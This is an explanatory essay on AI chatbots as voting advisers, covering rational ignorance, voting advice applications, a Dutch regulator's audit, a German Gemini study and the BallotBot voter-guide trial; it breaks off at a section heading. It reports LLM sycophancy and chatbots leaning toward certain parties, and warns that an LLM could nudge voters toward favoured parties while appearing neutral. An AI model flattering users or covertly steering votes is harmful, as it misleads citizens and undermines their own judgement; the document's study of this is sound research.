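# AI assistants for voters: supporting citizens' judgement or replacing it

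## Why voters need help, and what kinds of help there are

An AI assistant for voters is a chatbot or software agent that a citizen uses for help with a political choice, such as which party to support or how to vote on a ballot measure. Most run on large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained on text that answer in ordinary language. Some assistants only supply information. Others recommend a vote, and researchers have built or proposed agents to argue in public discussions or cast ballots in a citizen's name. The main question is whether these assistants can make voting and public debate better informed while citizens still judge for themselves. Decision support is help with information, reasoning or expression that leaves the choice to the citizen. In delegated representation, a person or system states views, bargains or votes on the citizen's behalf.

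### Why nobody studies the whole ballot

The economist Anthony Downs argued in *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957) that a voter who stays uninformed may be acting sensibly, an idea political scientists call rational ignorance. Studying the issues takes hours and benefits the voter only if that one ballot changes the result. If the chance of this is one in a million and the better outcome is worth $5,000 to the voter, the expected value of studying is half a cent. In a passage that DBx (2017) reproduces on the blog Cafe Hayek, Downs explained that this incentive is the same whatever other people do. A voter benefits from a well-informed electorate even without studying, and cannot repair a badly informed one alone. So the voter "refuses to get enough information to discover his true views", and since everyone has the same incentive, the election does not reflect what people would really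 consent to.

Christiano (2019) argues that much recent scepticism about democracy rests on a crude version of Downs's theory, and that there are ways to make citizens more politically equal even if Downs is right about the economics of information. The time and effort needed to become informed are not fixed, and anything that reduces them makes becoming informed more worthwhile.

Downs's argument also concerns self-interest, and many people read up on elections out of duty. But even they can face a long ballot. Californians voted on 29 propositions in 1988, a near record according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nader’s Proposal Is Sole Insurance Plan Favored*. The state's official voter guide for November 2024 was 144 pages long, with four or five pages on each proposition. In *BallotBot*, Ash, Galletta and Opocher surveyed a fairly well-educated sample of Californians about the guide. Of those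 who had received it, 54% said they usually or always read it, and only 44% found it clear.

Long ballots also tire voters. Each decision adds to their cognitive load, which is the attention, memory and effort demanded of them. *Ballot Position, Choice Fatigue, and Voter Behaviour* (Augenblick and Nicholson, 2016) measures the effect by comparing voters who met the same contest at different points on the ballot, because the number of local contests varies from place to place. Voters who had already made more decisions were more likely to skip the contest, vote for the status quo or pick the first name listed. Augenblick and Nicholson estimate that without this choice fatigue, abstentions would have fallen by 8%, and 6% of the propositions in their data would have passed instead of failing. The order in which propositions are listed relative to each other may matter less. Texas has drawn that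 order by lot since 1986, and a proposition's position has had almost no effect on its share of the vote.

Voters have similar difficulty in candidate elections. California lists candidates in the order of a random alphabet drawn before each election date. *Rational Inattention and the Size of Government* (Firoozi and Carney, 2025) used this to measure the effect of being listed first in 23,000 local contests. Candidates listed first gained about 1.5 percentage points on average. They gained almost nothing in races for mayor, but up to 4 points in races for obscure posts such as public finance officer. This is roughly what one would expect from Downs, since voters would give more attention to races where more is at stake and information is easier to find. The number of candidates also matters. In a survey experiment, *Less is more* (Cunow, Desposato and colleagues) found that people who faced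 many candidates learned less about them and made more voting errors than people who chose among a few.

### Shortcuts, old and new

Voters have always relied on other people's knowledge. They follow a party label, a newspaper's endorsement, a union leaflet, or a friend who reads about politics. The political scientists Arthur Lupia and Mathew McCubbins defended this habit in a Newswise release (1998). They argued that a reasoned choice requires "the ability to predict the consequences of actions" rather than full information, and that good advice can supply this ability.

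The best-known evidence comes from the California ballot of 1988, which carried five competing measures on insurance. Trial lawyers sponsored one, the consumer advocate Ralph Nader another, and the insurance industry two more, and the campaigns together spent over $80 million. Lupia (1994), in *Shortcuts Versus Encyclopedias*, surveyed voters on their knowledge of the measures and of the insurance industry's position on them. Among voters who knew little about the measures, those who knew the industry's position voted much as well-informed voters did, within three percentage points on every measure. Those who didn't know it differed from well-informed voters by far more, almost 50 points on Nader's proposal.

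This result is striking, but it comes from one election in which a large and unpopular industry had taken sides. Lupia also assumed that well-informed voters are better at turning their preferences into votes. *The Dilemma of Direct Democracy*, by Burnett, Garrett and McCubbins, tested that assumption in an exit poll of 1,002 San Diego voters in November 2008. The poll asked about Proposition 7, which would have made California's utilities generate half their power from renewable sources by 2025. As in 1988, voters who knew the cue (that the utilities opposed the measure) voted like voters who knew the facts. But neither group voted in line with its own stated views on energy more often than people who knew neither the cue nor the facts. Most voters voted in line with their views, whatever they knew. Most of the mismatches were among people who favoured renewable energy but voted no, which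 fits the idea that puzzled voters say no to be safe. Some of them may have understood the measure well and thought it badly drafted.

The value of a shortcut also depends on the adviser behind it. *The Democratic Dilemma* (Lupia 2004, slides) sets out a simple model in which a voter must choose between two options and an adviser, who may lie, says which is better. The voter believes with probability *c* that the adviser shares their interests. An adviser with shared interests tells the truth, and one with opposed interests lies. If the adviser certainly knows the answer and the voter starts out at 50–50, the voter should believe the advice with probability *c*. The advice is therefore worth following only when *c* is above one half. There must also be some chance that the adviser knows anything. Penalties for lying, or the prospect that someone will check, can substitute for trust. The voter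 chooses well only if these impressions of the adviser are correct.

AI advisers differ most from the older cues on that condition. Voters can guess what an electricity company wants from an energy measure, but it is much harder to tell which way a chatbot leans, or why. LLMs also tend to agree with a user's existing views (sycophancy), and an adviser that agrees with everything a voter says will seem to share the voter's interests whether or not it serves them.

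Since the 2000s, voters have also been able to use voting advice applications (VAAs), questionnaire tools that compare a user's policy answers with party positions by a fixed rule, usually giving more weight to the issues the user cares about. Germany's Wahl-O-Mat is among the most widely used. *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (Atkinson and Saproza, 2026) points out that the method behind these tools is nearly always public. By contrast, nobody can fully explain why an LLM named one party and not another. The developers' training choices may have tilted the answer in ways that are almost impossible to trace, and the answer may leave out promises a party made after the model's training data ended.

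Atkinson and Saproza, however, see two advantages of LLMs over VAAs. First, LLMs are built into search engines and messaging apps that millions of people already use, while VAAs mostly attract young, educated people who already follow politics and need the least help. Second, chatbot users can start with whatever matters to them and ask follow-up questions in plain language, while a VAA's designers decide in advance which issues to ask about. The people who have the most to gain from a chatbot's advice may therefore also be the least able to tell when it is wrong.

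### Preference and judgement

The studies of shortcuts all assess whether a voter made the right choice. Lupia counts a voter as competent if she makes the same choice she would have made with more information. Burnett and colleagues ask whether the vote fits the preference the voter reported. Research on VAAs measures congruence, meaning how closely a party's positions match the voter's own. The last two approaches treat the voter's preferences as already settled.

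Citizen judgement involves more than having a preference. A person weighs reasons for themselves, and their preferences may form or change as they do so. A pollster who asks "do you favour rent control?" records a preference. A tenant makes a judgement if they hear that rent control might slow the building of new homes, think about who would bear that cost, and then settle on an answer. A preference and a judgement may well lead to the same answer.

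Theorists of deliberation, in which citizens exchange reasons and may change their views before a decision, care about the difference for two reasons. The first is that people do change their minds. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, cite studies of organised citizen forums in which participants learned facts, noticed concerns they had not considered and moved towards more moderate positions. The second is legitimacy. On this view, the losers of a vote are owed reasons they could accept, and people are more willing to live with a result they dislike if they think the process was fair. Adding up the preferences people arrived with provides none of this. However, the evidence comes mostly from forums with trained facilitators and at most a few hundred participants, so one person alone with a chatbot may not get the same benefits.

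How much this matters for AI depends on which standard one accepts. If a perfectly accurate adviser told every voter which way to vote, and every voter obeyed, the electorate would be fully competent by Lupia's test but would have stopped governing itself by the deliberative one, since no one would have weighed anything. Lupia fairly replies that most legislators rely on shortcuts for most bills, and it seems odd to ask more of a citizen who has a job and 29 propositions to vote on. Enríquez and colleagues seek a middle course in which AI makes information easier to get without replacing the slow work of thinking, and LLMs are kept "at arm's length" from formal decisions. This distinction is sensible but hard to maintain in practice, because summarising a debate already involves choosing which arguments to leave out.

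### Five roles for an assistant

An endorsement can only offer advice, but an LLM can also question, draft, negotiate and, if someone connects it to the right system, act. An invented example shows how much these jobs differ. Joan rents a flat in Oakland, and her brother lets out a house nearby. She has to vote on Proposition 33, a real measure from November 2024. It would have repealed a state law, the Costa-Hawkins Rental Housing Act, and so allowed cities and counties to impose rent control on single-family homes and new buildings. Ash and colleagues report that supporters saw it as protection for tenants in a housing crisis, while critics warned that it would discourage building.

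**Informing.** Joan asks what the measure would change. The assistant explains that the measure would let her city cap rents but would not cap any itself, and gives her the main arguments on each side. She decides what to make of them. The danger is that the answer could be wrong or one-sided.

**Prompting reflection.** The assistant asks Joan whether she would still want rent control if fewer flats were built as a result, and whether the law should treat her brother like a company that owns 500 homes. It offers no answers of its own, and she may finish less certain than she began.

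**Recommending.** Joan says she wants lower rents and, a little less strongly, more building. The assistant tells her to vote yes. VAAs work at this level too, with parties in place of ballot measures. Joan still marks the ballot, but the assistant may have done the weighing for her, especially if she takes its advice without asking how it reached it.

**Speaking for the citizen.** The city council opens an online consultation on rents, and Joan's AI agent takes part while she is at work. It states her view, answers a landlord's objection and accepts a compromise. This is delegated representation. An AI agent authorised to do this for one named person is an AI proxy. If Joan had instead used a chatbot to tidy up a letter, then read and sent it herself, that would still have been decision support.

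**Voting for the citizen.** The agent infers from what it knows about Joan how she would vote on Proposition 33, and casts the vote for her. She might never learn that the measure was on the ballot. Some people have proposed such proxies, and there is lively debate about whether they are desirable.

These roles run from less to more delegation, but a system's role does not determine how much judging the citizen does. Joan could copy a recommendation without thinking, or she could look for arguments against it. A tool that only informs her can still steer her by what it leaves out. Five more specific questions help in assessing any particular system.

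1. *Who states the preference?* Joan may say what she wants in her own words, or a model may infer it from her age, her postcode and her old messages. In the second case she may never have held the view that the system acts on.
2. *Does the system recommend?* Some assistants refuse to name a party or a side. Others do so when pressed, and a one-sided summary can amount to a recommendation without the word.
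3. *Can the citizen check its reasons?* Joan can look up a page of the voter guide, and she can work through a published matching rule by hand. An LLM's account of why it suggested yes is more text from the same model, and may not describe what produced the suggestion.
4. *Does anything happen without the citizen's act?* A draft comment that waits for Joan to press "send" leaves her in charge in a way that an agent with standing permission to post does not.
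5. *Do errors get corrected?* Someone has to notice the mistake, and in time. If the assistant tells Joan that Proposition 33 would freeze her rent, she has until she votes to find out that this is false. If a proxy has already voted on the same misunderstanding, it is too late, and with a secret ballot she may have no way of knowing.

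## Chatbots tested against voting advice applications in the Netherlands and Germany

Recommending a party is probably the easiest of the five roles to test, because voting advice applications (VAAs) already do it by a public rule. A researcher can give a chatbot the answers a voter would enter in a VAA and check whether it recommends the same party. The Dutch data protection authority did this in 2025 and concluded that chatbots were unfit to give voting advice. Atkinson and Saproza ran a similar test on German data in 2026 and got much more encouraging results, although they too found a strong lean towards one party.

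Voting advice applications are well established in both countries. The Dutch StemWijzer had 6,500 users when it first went online in 1998 and over 9 million in 2023, and Germans used the Wahl-O-Mat about 26 million times during the 2025 federal election. Only a minority use chatbots this way so far. Before the Dutch election of 29 October 2025, de León, Votta and colleagues asked 1,220 citizens how likely they were to turn to ChatGPT or a similar tool for advice on candidates, parties or election issues. One in ten said they were likely to, and another 13% said they might. The likely users made up 17.2% of people under 35 and 5.9% of those aged 55 and over. De León and colleagues extrapolate to 1.8 million people, which looks too high, since a tenth of the Dutch electorate of roughly 13 million is 1.3 million. Their question also covered advice on issues, so the likely users may include people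 who would ask a chatbot to explain nitrogen rules but not which party to vote for.

### The Dutch audit

Eight days before that election, the data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2025), published *AP warns*, which compared four chatbots with StemWijzer and Kieskompas, the two established Dutch VAAs. The chatbots were ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Le Chat, from the French company Mistral. Each VAA asks voters about 30 questions.

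The authority invented voter profiles based on the Dutch voting aids and distributed them so that centrist parties had as many as the others, according to Firstpost's *Don’t let AI chatbots tell you how to vote, Dutch watchdog warns* (2025). Each profile was a set of views typical of one party's supporters, so that party should have ranked first. The authority then asked the chatbots for the three parties that best matched each profile. Press accounts differ on the number of profiles. Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien (2025), in *Fact check*, give 200 for each party in parliament, or 3,000 for fifteen parties, while Al Jazeera's *Don’t ask AI for advice on how to vote, Dutch watchdog warns* (2025) gives 1,500 in all. Either number is large enough to rule out chance as the reason for the main result.

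In over 56% of cases the chatbots put one of the same two parties first, either the PVV, the hard-right party of Geert Wilders, or GroenLinks-PvdA, a green and labour alliance. For one chatbot the figure was over 80%. Dutch News' *Chatbots make “unreliable” voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025) gives the split as 30% for the PVV and 25% for GroenLinks-PvdA. If the profiles were spread evenly over fifteen parties, these two should together have come first in about 13% of cases, about a quarter as often as they did.

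As a result, the liberal parties D66 and VVD, the Socialist Party and the Party for the Animals came first much less often. The farmers' party BBB, the Christian Democrats (CDA), the Calvinist SGP and the left-leaning DENK almost never came first, even when a profile matched one of them exactly.

The authority blamed the way chatbots work. They are not designed as voting aids, and their answers come from training data that nobody can verify and from web pages that may be wrong or out of date. Joost van der Burgt, who managed the project, told Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien that a language model predicts likely words, so it tends to suggest the right-wing party that seems a "safe choice" to someone with right-wing views, and it may fail to separate parties that agree on most issues. This fits the chatbots' tendency to recommend the two parties then leading the forecasts. It fits less well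 with the audit's finding that they recommended JA21 surprisingly often, since JA21 is a fairly young right-wing party with much less media coverage. Van der Burgt also said that nobody outside the companies, including the authority, can find out why a chatbot gives a particular answer, so his explanation remains an informed guess.

The authority asked voters not to use chatbots for voting advice, and asked providers to stop their systems from giving it. Van der Burgt pointed out that chatbots already refuse some requests, such as those for help with improvised weapons, and wanted them to refuse requests for voting advice too. The authority also thought that systems giving voting advice should meet the strict standards that EU law sets for high-risk AI. It did not object to every political use of chatbots, and accepted that they can make election information easier to get.

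The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens also maintained that StemWijzer and Kieskompas do not give voting advice and only show where parties stand and which ones fit the user best. This is a fine distinction, since voters will probably take the party at the top of the list as advice. But unlike a chatbot asked for one name, these tools show which parties came close and let the voter look up how each party answered each question.

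Before the municipal elections of March 2026, Dutch media reported faulty AI-generated voting aids in Gouda, Leiden and De Ronde Venen, at least one of which recommended parties that were not standing. These websites resemble a VAA but use an LLM to do the matching. One of them, keus.nl, ran on Anthropic's Claude, and its creator has since taken it offline. In written answers to questions about these websites, published in the *Aanhangsel van de Handelingen* (2026) of the Tweede Kamer, the lower house, the interior minister wrote that the tools' answers stay unreliable even under very strict instructions, and that no Dutch body has the power to act against faulty AI voting aids. The government had so far kept out of voting aids to stay neutral. Partly because of the audit, however, the minister had begun talks with LLM providers and was considering whether the state should have a role. According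 to *The Blind Spot in the Booth*, a post on Beeble's company blog, the authority also ran a new test, in which fewer than 1% of recommendations named a local party.

### How a matching rule turns answers into advice

The authority treated the VAAs as the standard, but a VAA's advice also depends on choices that somebody made. The usual rule adds up the gaps between voter and party, weighted by importance. Atkinson and Saproza write it like this:

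congruence = −Σ *w* |*x* − *z*|

Here *x* is the voter's position on an issue, *z* is the party's position on the same issue, and *w* is how important the issue is to the voter. The vertical bars mean that only the size of the gap between the two positions counts, not its direction. The Σ means that the results for all the issues are added together. The minus sign makes higher scores better, so a party that agrees with the voter on everything scores zero and each disagreement lowers the score.

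Suppose a German voter rates her position on three issues from 1 to 11 and the importance of each from 1 to 5. Higher position scores mean more support for restricting immigration, lowering taxes at the expense of social services, and putting economic growth before climate protection. She wants immigration somewhat restricted and cares about this a great deal. She is in the middle on taxes and wants climate protection to come before economic growth.

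| Issue | Voter (*x*) | Importance (*w*) | Party A (*z*) | Party B (*z*) | A's weighted gap | B's weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 8 | 5 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 20 |
| Taxes and services | 6 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Climate and growth | 3 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 8 | 0 |
| Congruence | | | | | −14 | −20 |

Party A wins by six points because it agrees with her on the issue she cares about most. Without the weights, simply adding the gaps gives Party A −5 and Party B −4, so the advice switches to B even though neither the voter nor the parties have changed their positions.

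Some designers square each gap before adding them up, so that one large disagreement counts for more than several small ones. Without weights, this gives −13 for A and −16 for B, so A wins again. The choice of questions can also change the result. If the questionnaire had left out immigration, Party B would have matched the voter perfectly and won under any of these rules.

A leaflet from Utrecht University explains that Dutch voting aids count "neutral" as an opinion but leave a question out of the calculation if the user picks "no opinion". The voter in the example put herself at 6 on taxes, the middle of the scale. If she did so because she had never thought about taxes, she should have picked "no opinion". Under the unweighted rule, that would have changed her result from B to A, by −2 to −4. Mistakes of this kind are probably common. Jianlong Zhu, a researcher at Saarland University,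 told Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien that Wahl-O-Mat users who meet ten unfamiliar concepts among its 38 statements end up clicking at random.

These effects also appear in real data. *The New Mathematics of Democracy* (2026), a survey of mathematical work on voting, describes research on the Swiss platform Smartvote which found that seemingly small choices about the distance measure, weights and questions can substantially change the recommendations. Candidates can also manipulate the recommendations by slightly misstating their positions.

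It isn't obvious which rule is right, because whether one large disagreement with a party is worse than two small ones is a political judgement. A VAA's designers make that judgement for the user, but they publish the rule they chose. A voter who dislikes the rule can recalculate the result with a different one, as above, and a critic can show that the published rule favours a certain kind of party.

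### Gemini as adviser to German voters

Atkinson and Saproza wanted to know whether an ordinary LLM could do the same job. They used the answers of real voters in the German Longitudinal Election Study, an academic survey that interviewed people after the February 2025 federal election. It asked respondents for their positions on the three issues in the example and how important each was to them. Of the 7,337 respondents, 6,022 said they had voted.

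Atkinson and Saproza uploaded the answers to Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, in files of 20 respondents each. The prompt told the model to write the name of the party that each person should vote for, and nothing else. They held back age, education, class and other personal details, because they wanted advice on the basis of policy views alone. (Their list of the columns they kept does include the party each respondent had voted for. They write elsewhere that Gemini received only preferences and priorities, but if that column was in the uploaded files it could have affected the advice.)

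They compared Gemini's answers with those of what they call the expert model. This model applies the formula above to party positions from the Chapel Hill survey, in which political scientists place parties on policy scales, and recommends whichever of seven parties scores highest. It stands in for a VAA, though it is much simpler than the Wahl-O-Mat, which compares users' answers to several dozen statements with the parties' own answers.

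Gemini named the same party as the expert model for just under 70% of voters. For the other 32%, it named a party that fitted them less well on the three issues. Atkinson and Saproza call this shortfall "congruence missed", which is the best available score minus the score of the party Gemini named.

They also compared the advice with how people had voted. "Congruence gained" is the score of the party Gemini named minus the score of the party the person chose. Following Gemini would have given just over half of the voters a closer match and about 12% a worse one. Just over a third had already voted for the party it named. The average gain was 7.84 points, slightly more than the gap between parties A and B in the example. Since the top weight is 5, this is like moving about 1.5 points closer to one's party on a single issue of the highest importance.

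The gains were largest for the people whom VAAs tend to miss. After adjusting for vote choice and other characteristics, the predicted gain was 43% higher for voters with the least interest in politics than for those with the most, and 32% higher for the least educated than for the most educated. Older voters also gained more, while gender and social class made no significant difference. Gemini fell short of the expert model by about the same amount in nearly every group, though older voters did slightly worse. Its advice was therefore about as good for uninterested voters as for interested ones, who had less room to improve.

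These gains are less impressive than they sound. Atkinson and Saproza graded Gemini's advice on the same three survey answers it had been given, while the real voters were choosing on everything they cared about. Almost any adviser that makes sensible use of the three answers will beat the real vote on this test, and the expert model cannot do worse than the real vote, because it picks the top-scoring party by definition. Careless survey answers also inflate the gains. Someone who ticked 9 on immigration but really stands at 6 will seem to have voted for the wrong party. People with little interest in politics may well give more careless answers, which could explain part of their larger gain. Atkinson and Saproza call the comparison an initial test and say that failing it would have been a bad sign. Gemini's agreement with the expert model is better evidence of the quality of its advice.

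In the same comparison, Gemini recommended the far-right AfD more often than the expert model did, to 29% of the sample against about 19%. Just under 15% of respondents said they had voted for the party. Gemini recommended Die Linke, the furthest left of the main parties, to under 2% of voters, against 5% in the expert model. It hardly ever recommended the BSW, which is left-wing on the economy but restrictive on immigration.

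Most of the errors moved voters between parties on the same side of politics. The extra AfD recommendations went mainly to people whom the formula would have matched with the Christian Democrats (CDU/CSU) or the liberal FDP, and most of Die Linke's missing voters went to the Social Democrats. The main exception was a sizeable group that Gemini moved from the Social Democrats to the CDU/CSU. The Dutch pattern was similar, with one party on each side gaining voters from its neighbours.

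One possible explanation is that the AfD appears more often in the training data than Die Linke or the BSW, because it has received so much media and scholarly attention. But that doesn't easily explain why the CDU/CSU, which is also well known, lost voters to the AfD. Gemini may also have placed the parties differently from the experts. If it treated the CDU/CSU as softer on immigration than the experts did, voters who wanted strict limits would move to the AfD. This is plausible because other research that Atkinson and Saproza cite found that LLMs have trouble reproducing German parties' own Wahl-O-Mat answers.

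A third possibility is that Gemini used what political scientists call a directional rule rather than distance. Under this rule, voters prefer a party that is firmly on their side of an issue to one that stands exactly where they do. Suppose a voter is at 8 on immigration, the middle is 6, and two parties are at 8 and 11. The distance rule picks the party at 8. A directional rule multiplies the voter's distance from the middle by the party's, which gives 2 × 2 = 4 for the party at 8 and 2 × 5 = 10 for the party at 11, so it picks the more extreme party. This would explain why Gemini recommended the AfD to moderately right-wing voters. But it would also predict Die Linke for left-wing voters, and Gemini recommended the more moderate Social Democrats to many of them. None of the three explanations fits both sides of the spectrum well.

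### Why the two studies read so differently

Some of the difference may come from the models. The Dutch authority tested the October 2025 versions of four chatbots, while Atkinson and Saproza's paper came out thirteen months later and covers a single model. The lean also varies across models and tasks. In an earlier study that Atkinson and Saproza cite, ChatGPT 3.5 predicted how Germans had voted in 2017 and overestimated support for Die Linke, the party that Gemini almost left out.

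The mix of voters matters at least as much. The Dutch test used as many profiles for small parties as for large ones, whereas the German sample roughly followed the electorate, in which most people are close to a large party. If Atkinson and Saproza had used equal numbers of profiles for their seven parties, Die Linke and the BSW would have made up 29% of the sample, and Gemini would probably have got most of those profiles wrong. The Dutch design is better for testing whether a chatbot treats parties fairly, while the German one comes closer to showing how many voters would get poor advice.

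The Dutch task was also harder. The chatbots had to handle about fifteen parties and voter profiles based on much longer questionnaires. In the German test, Gemini had to place seven parties on three of the most heavily reported conflicts in German politics, with each voter's priorities stated in numbers. Real users rarely state their preferences so precisely, and a newsroom experiment in the same month as the Dutch audit shows how much this can matter. IO+'s *AI knows who you should vote for* reports that 47 employees of the radio station BNR asked four chatbots which single party to choose if they wanted the Netherlands to do well, without mentioning their own views. ChatGPT named D66 three quarters of the time, and Grok usually named the VVD. Both parties rarely came first in the authority's test. Gemini's answer varied, partly with the user's chat history, and Microsoft's Copilot declined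 to name a party.

The two studies also judged the chatbots by different standards. The authority checked whether the chatbot put the right party first. Atkinson and Saproza's most encouraging figure measures whether the chatbot's advice was better than the choices people had made without it. By the authority's standard, Gemini failed almost a third of German voters. A chatbot can therefore be a poor substitute for a VAA and still do better than a voter's unaided choice, at least on the issues included in the calculation.

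The choice among distance-based matching rules cannot explain the Dutch finding that a chatbot can leave out the CDA even when a voter agrees with the party on everything. Such a voter has a gap of zero with the CDA on every issue, so the party gets the highest possible score whether or not the rule uses weights or squares the gaps. A chatbot that leaves it out must be working from wrong party positions or from something other than distance.

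### What three issues leave out

In the German study, people who had voted for Die Linke and the BSW gained the most, nine or ten points more than CDU/CSU voters by Atkinson and Saproza's estimate. Gemini hardly ever named either party, so in effect it recommended that nearly all of these people vote for a different one, and the change was scored as an improvement. But many of them may have had good reasons for their vote that the three issues did not cover, such as rents or, for BSW voters, opposition to arming Ukraine. A low score on those issues therefore does not show that they chose badly.

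Voters have many reasons besides policy positions for choosing a party. Atkinson and Saproza mention the damage that the FDP suffered from its time in an unpopular coalition, and the stigma of voting for the AfD. A voter may also consider which leaders she trusts and what will happen after the election. In Germany a party with less than 5% of the vote normally wins no seats, so voting for a tiny party may achieve nothing, even if it matches her views perfectly. In the Netherlands, Al Jazeera reported that the other major parties had ruled out supporting the PVV in power. A right-wing voter who wanted her views represented in government would want to know that before taking a chatbot's advice to vote for the PVV.

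VAAs mostly leave these things out too. A chatbot could bring them up, which may be its real advantage over a questionnaire, but neither study allowed for this. The authority asked for a list of parties, and Atkinson and Saproza asked for one name without comment. No real voters took part in either study, so we can't tell whether people would have followed the advice or argued with it. The test inputs were also opinions that were already formed. In both studies the system did all the weighing, and nobody had a chance to reconsider how much immigration mattered to them compared with the climate.

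### What a voter can check

When Atkinson and Saproza repeated the whole exercise, Gemini named the same party for 85% of voters, so about one in seven would have received different advice just by asking again. A VAA always gives the same result for the same answers. But each party's share of the recommendations was almost identical in the two runs, so the lean towards the AfD was not a chance result of one run.

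A voter could discover the instability by asking twice, but she could not detect the lean from a single recommendation of the AfD or the PVV, which looks reasonable to someone with right-wing views. Detecting it requires submitting thousands of profiles and counting the results. Even then, she could not tell from the count whether her own advice was among the mistakes, or where the lean came from. Atkinson and Saproza warn that, at worst, an LLM could nudge voters towards favoured parties while appearing neutral, and it could do so with every voter who consults it.

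The authority said chatbots should refuse to recommend parties. Some developers already discourage their models from doing so, but Atkinson and Saproza found that most of the models they tried would recommend a party when pressed. A firm refusal would prevent slanted recommendations. But if the German results are even roughly right, many of the people who would gain most from help never open a VAA, and they would lose another source of it. A possible compromise is for the chatbot to explain the issues and help voters settle their positions and priorities, and for a published formula to match them with parties. Voters could then check how their matches were calculated, although the chatbot's explanations could still be slanted.

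## Chatbots that answer from a voter guide or party documents

A chatbot that explains the issues and leaves the choice to the voter has to be accurate and fair. One way to try to achieve this is to make it answer from a document that people already trust. Researchers tested several such chatbots around the 2024 elections. The best documented is BallotBot, which Ash and colleagues built to answer questions about three California ballot measures using the state's official voter guide.

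BallotBot uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a method that gives a chatbot passages from chosen documents to answer from. In a typical RAG system, a program cuts the document into short passages and turns each one into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that passages on similar subjects get similar numbers. When a user asks a question, the program turns it into numbers too, finds the passages with the closest numbers, and sends them to the model with the question and an instruction to answer only from those passages. Suppose Joan, the Oakland tenant, asks whether Proposition 33 would let her city cap the rent on her brother's house. The guide doesn't mention her brother, but the search should still find the passage about rent control on single-family homes, which the model can then put in plain words.

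The search may miss the right passage, or the model may add something that the passage doesn't support. BallotBot had a fixed reply for questions it could not answer from the guide, and gave it in 746 of 6,805 exchanges (about 11%). This is mostly a strength, since a chatbot not restricted to the guide would probably have tried to answer.

Ash and colleagues published a sample conversation that contains an error of the second kind. The user asked whether lawmakers had considered job losses from Proposition 32, which would have raised the minimum wage to $18 an hour. BallotBot answered that they had, but it cited only the measure's opponents and the state's Legislative Analyst, who expected the number of jobs to rise or fall by less than a quarter of 1%. The estimate was useful and came from the guide, but nothing in the answer showed that lawmakers had considered job losses.

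### BallotBot against the guide itself

About four weeks before the November 2024 election, Ash and colleagues recruited 1,463 California voters online, fewer than the 2,400 they had planned for when they registered the trial. They assigned each voter at random to Proposition 32, Proposition 33 or Proposition 36, which raised penalties for certain drug and theft crimes. Half the voters received the guide's pages on their measure, and the other half received BallotBot. Since both groups had the same text to draw on, any difference between them should come from the chatbot rather than from better information.

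The participants were not typical Californians. Four in five were highly educated, and Democrats outnumbered Republicans by three to one. Among guide users who later reported their vote, 66% had backed the higher minimum wage, which lost statewide with 49%.

Each participant answered five multiple-choice questions with the guide or chatbot open on the same page, and earned 20 cents for each correct answer. Two questions were basic, with answers on the first page or two of the guide. The other three were in-depth and drew on the later analysis or the campaigners' arguments. One was about the fraction of Californians who live in places that already have local rent control (a quarter). The questions were worded differently from the guide so that participants couldn't find the answers with a simple text search.

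The table gives the main results. The BallotBot figures are the guide group's average plus the effect that Ash and colleagues estimated.

| Outcome | Voter guide | BallotBot |
|---|---|---|
| In-depth questions correct | 75.7% | 89.4% |
| Basic questions correct | 82.1% | 81.2% |
| Seconds per in-depth question | 67.6 | 60.8 |
| Seconds per basic question | 52.6 | 58.1 |
| Confident but wrong, in-depth questions | 24.8% | 11.2% |
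| Opened information on another measure | 6.8% | 11.6% |
| Quiz a week later, without the source | 66.2% | 65.9% |

BallotBot users did 18% better on in-depth questions, and their error rate fell by more than half. They did no better on basic questions, which readers of the guide could answer with little help.

They also took 10% less time on in-depth questions, but this result is less certain. When Ash and colleagues repeated the analysis with the logarithm of time, which reduces the influence of a few very slow answers, the saving shrank to about 4% and was no longer statistically significant. BallotBot users were still clearly slower on basic questions.

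The accuracy result is solid, but it shows how well people could find answers rather than how well they understood the measure. In about 35% of exchanges, users just pasted the quiz question into BallotBot. Someone who does this and ticks the matching answer may learn very little about rent control.

BallotBot users were also about half as likely to be confident of a wrong answer to an in-depth question. Ash and colleagues conclude that the chatbot helped people judge their own performance, but users may simply have had fewer wrong answers to be confident about. Wrong answers fell by 13.7 percentage points and confident wrong answers by 13.6, while users' average confidence did not change.

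### Putting a price on information

Ash and colleagues used a bidding task to measure the cost of information, on which Downs's theory depends. Each participant said how much money they would want, up to a dollar, for answering one more question with the same source. A computer then drew a random amount in the same range. If the participant had asked for more than that amount, there was no question and no payment. Otherwise, the participant answered the question and got paid.

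In the standard version of this task, the payment is the amount drawn, so it is best for a voter to ask for the lowest amount she would accept for answering. Suppose that amount is 30 cents. If she asks for 50 cents and the draw is 40, she misses a payment that would have left her 10 cents better off. If she asks for 10 cents and the draw is 20, she has to answer for 10 cents less than her minimum.

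But Ash and colleagues write that participants received the amount they had bid, not the amount drawn. That rule rewards asking for more than one's true price. A voter whose trouble is worth *c* dollars gains *b* − *c* if the computer accepts her bid *b*, which happens with probability 1 − *b*. Her expected gain, (1 − *b*)(*b* − *c*), is highest when *b* = (1 + *c*)/2, so the voter above should ask for 65 cents. Most participants probably didn't work this out, because the average bid was about 45 cents, and someone who had would ask for 50 even if answering were no trouble. The bids still measure how much voters mind answering less accurately than they would under the standard rule.

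BallotBot made no difference to the average bid, but it lowered some bids in the half of the sample that Ash and colleagues had randomly chosen to see their quiz scores first. In that half, BallotBot users who had known little about their measure asked for about 6 cents less than comparable guide users, and those without a college degree asked for about 12 cents less. There was no similar difference among people who hadn't seen their scores. Perhaps people need to see how well they did before they trust the tool. Lower bids from these two groups would be encouraging, since they most need information that is easier to get, but the result for people without a degree rests on only 123 participants.

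Ash and colleagues also looked for signs of curiosity. At the start, participants had written down questions whose answers would help them decide how to vote, and later they could look these up without being paid for it. BallotBot users spent about 44 seconds on this and guide users 25, but both groups found an answer about 73% of the time. Ash and colleagues treat the extra time as engagement, although in the quiz they had treated time as a burden. Some of that time may just be typing and waiting. Better evidence comes from the end of the survey, where BallotBot users were more likely than guide users to open information on the other two measures with nothing to gain from it, though almost nine in ten BallotBot users still did not.

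### A week later

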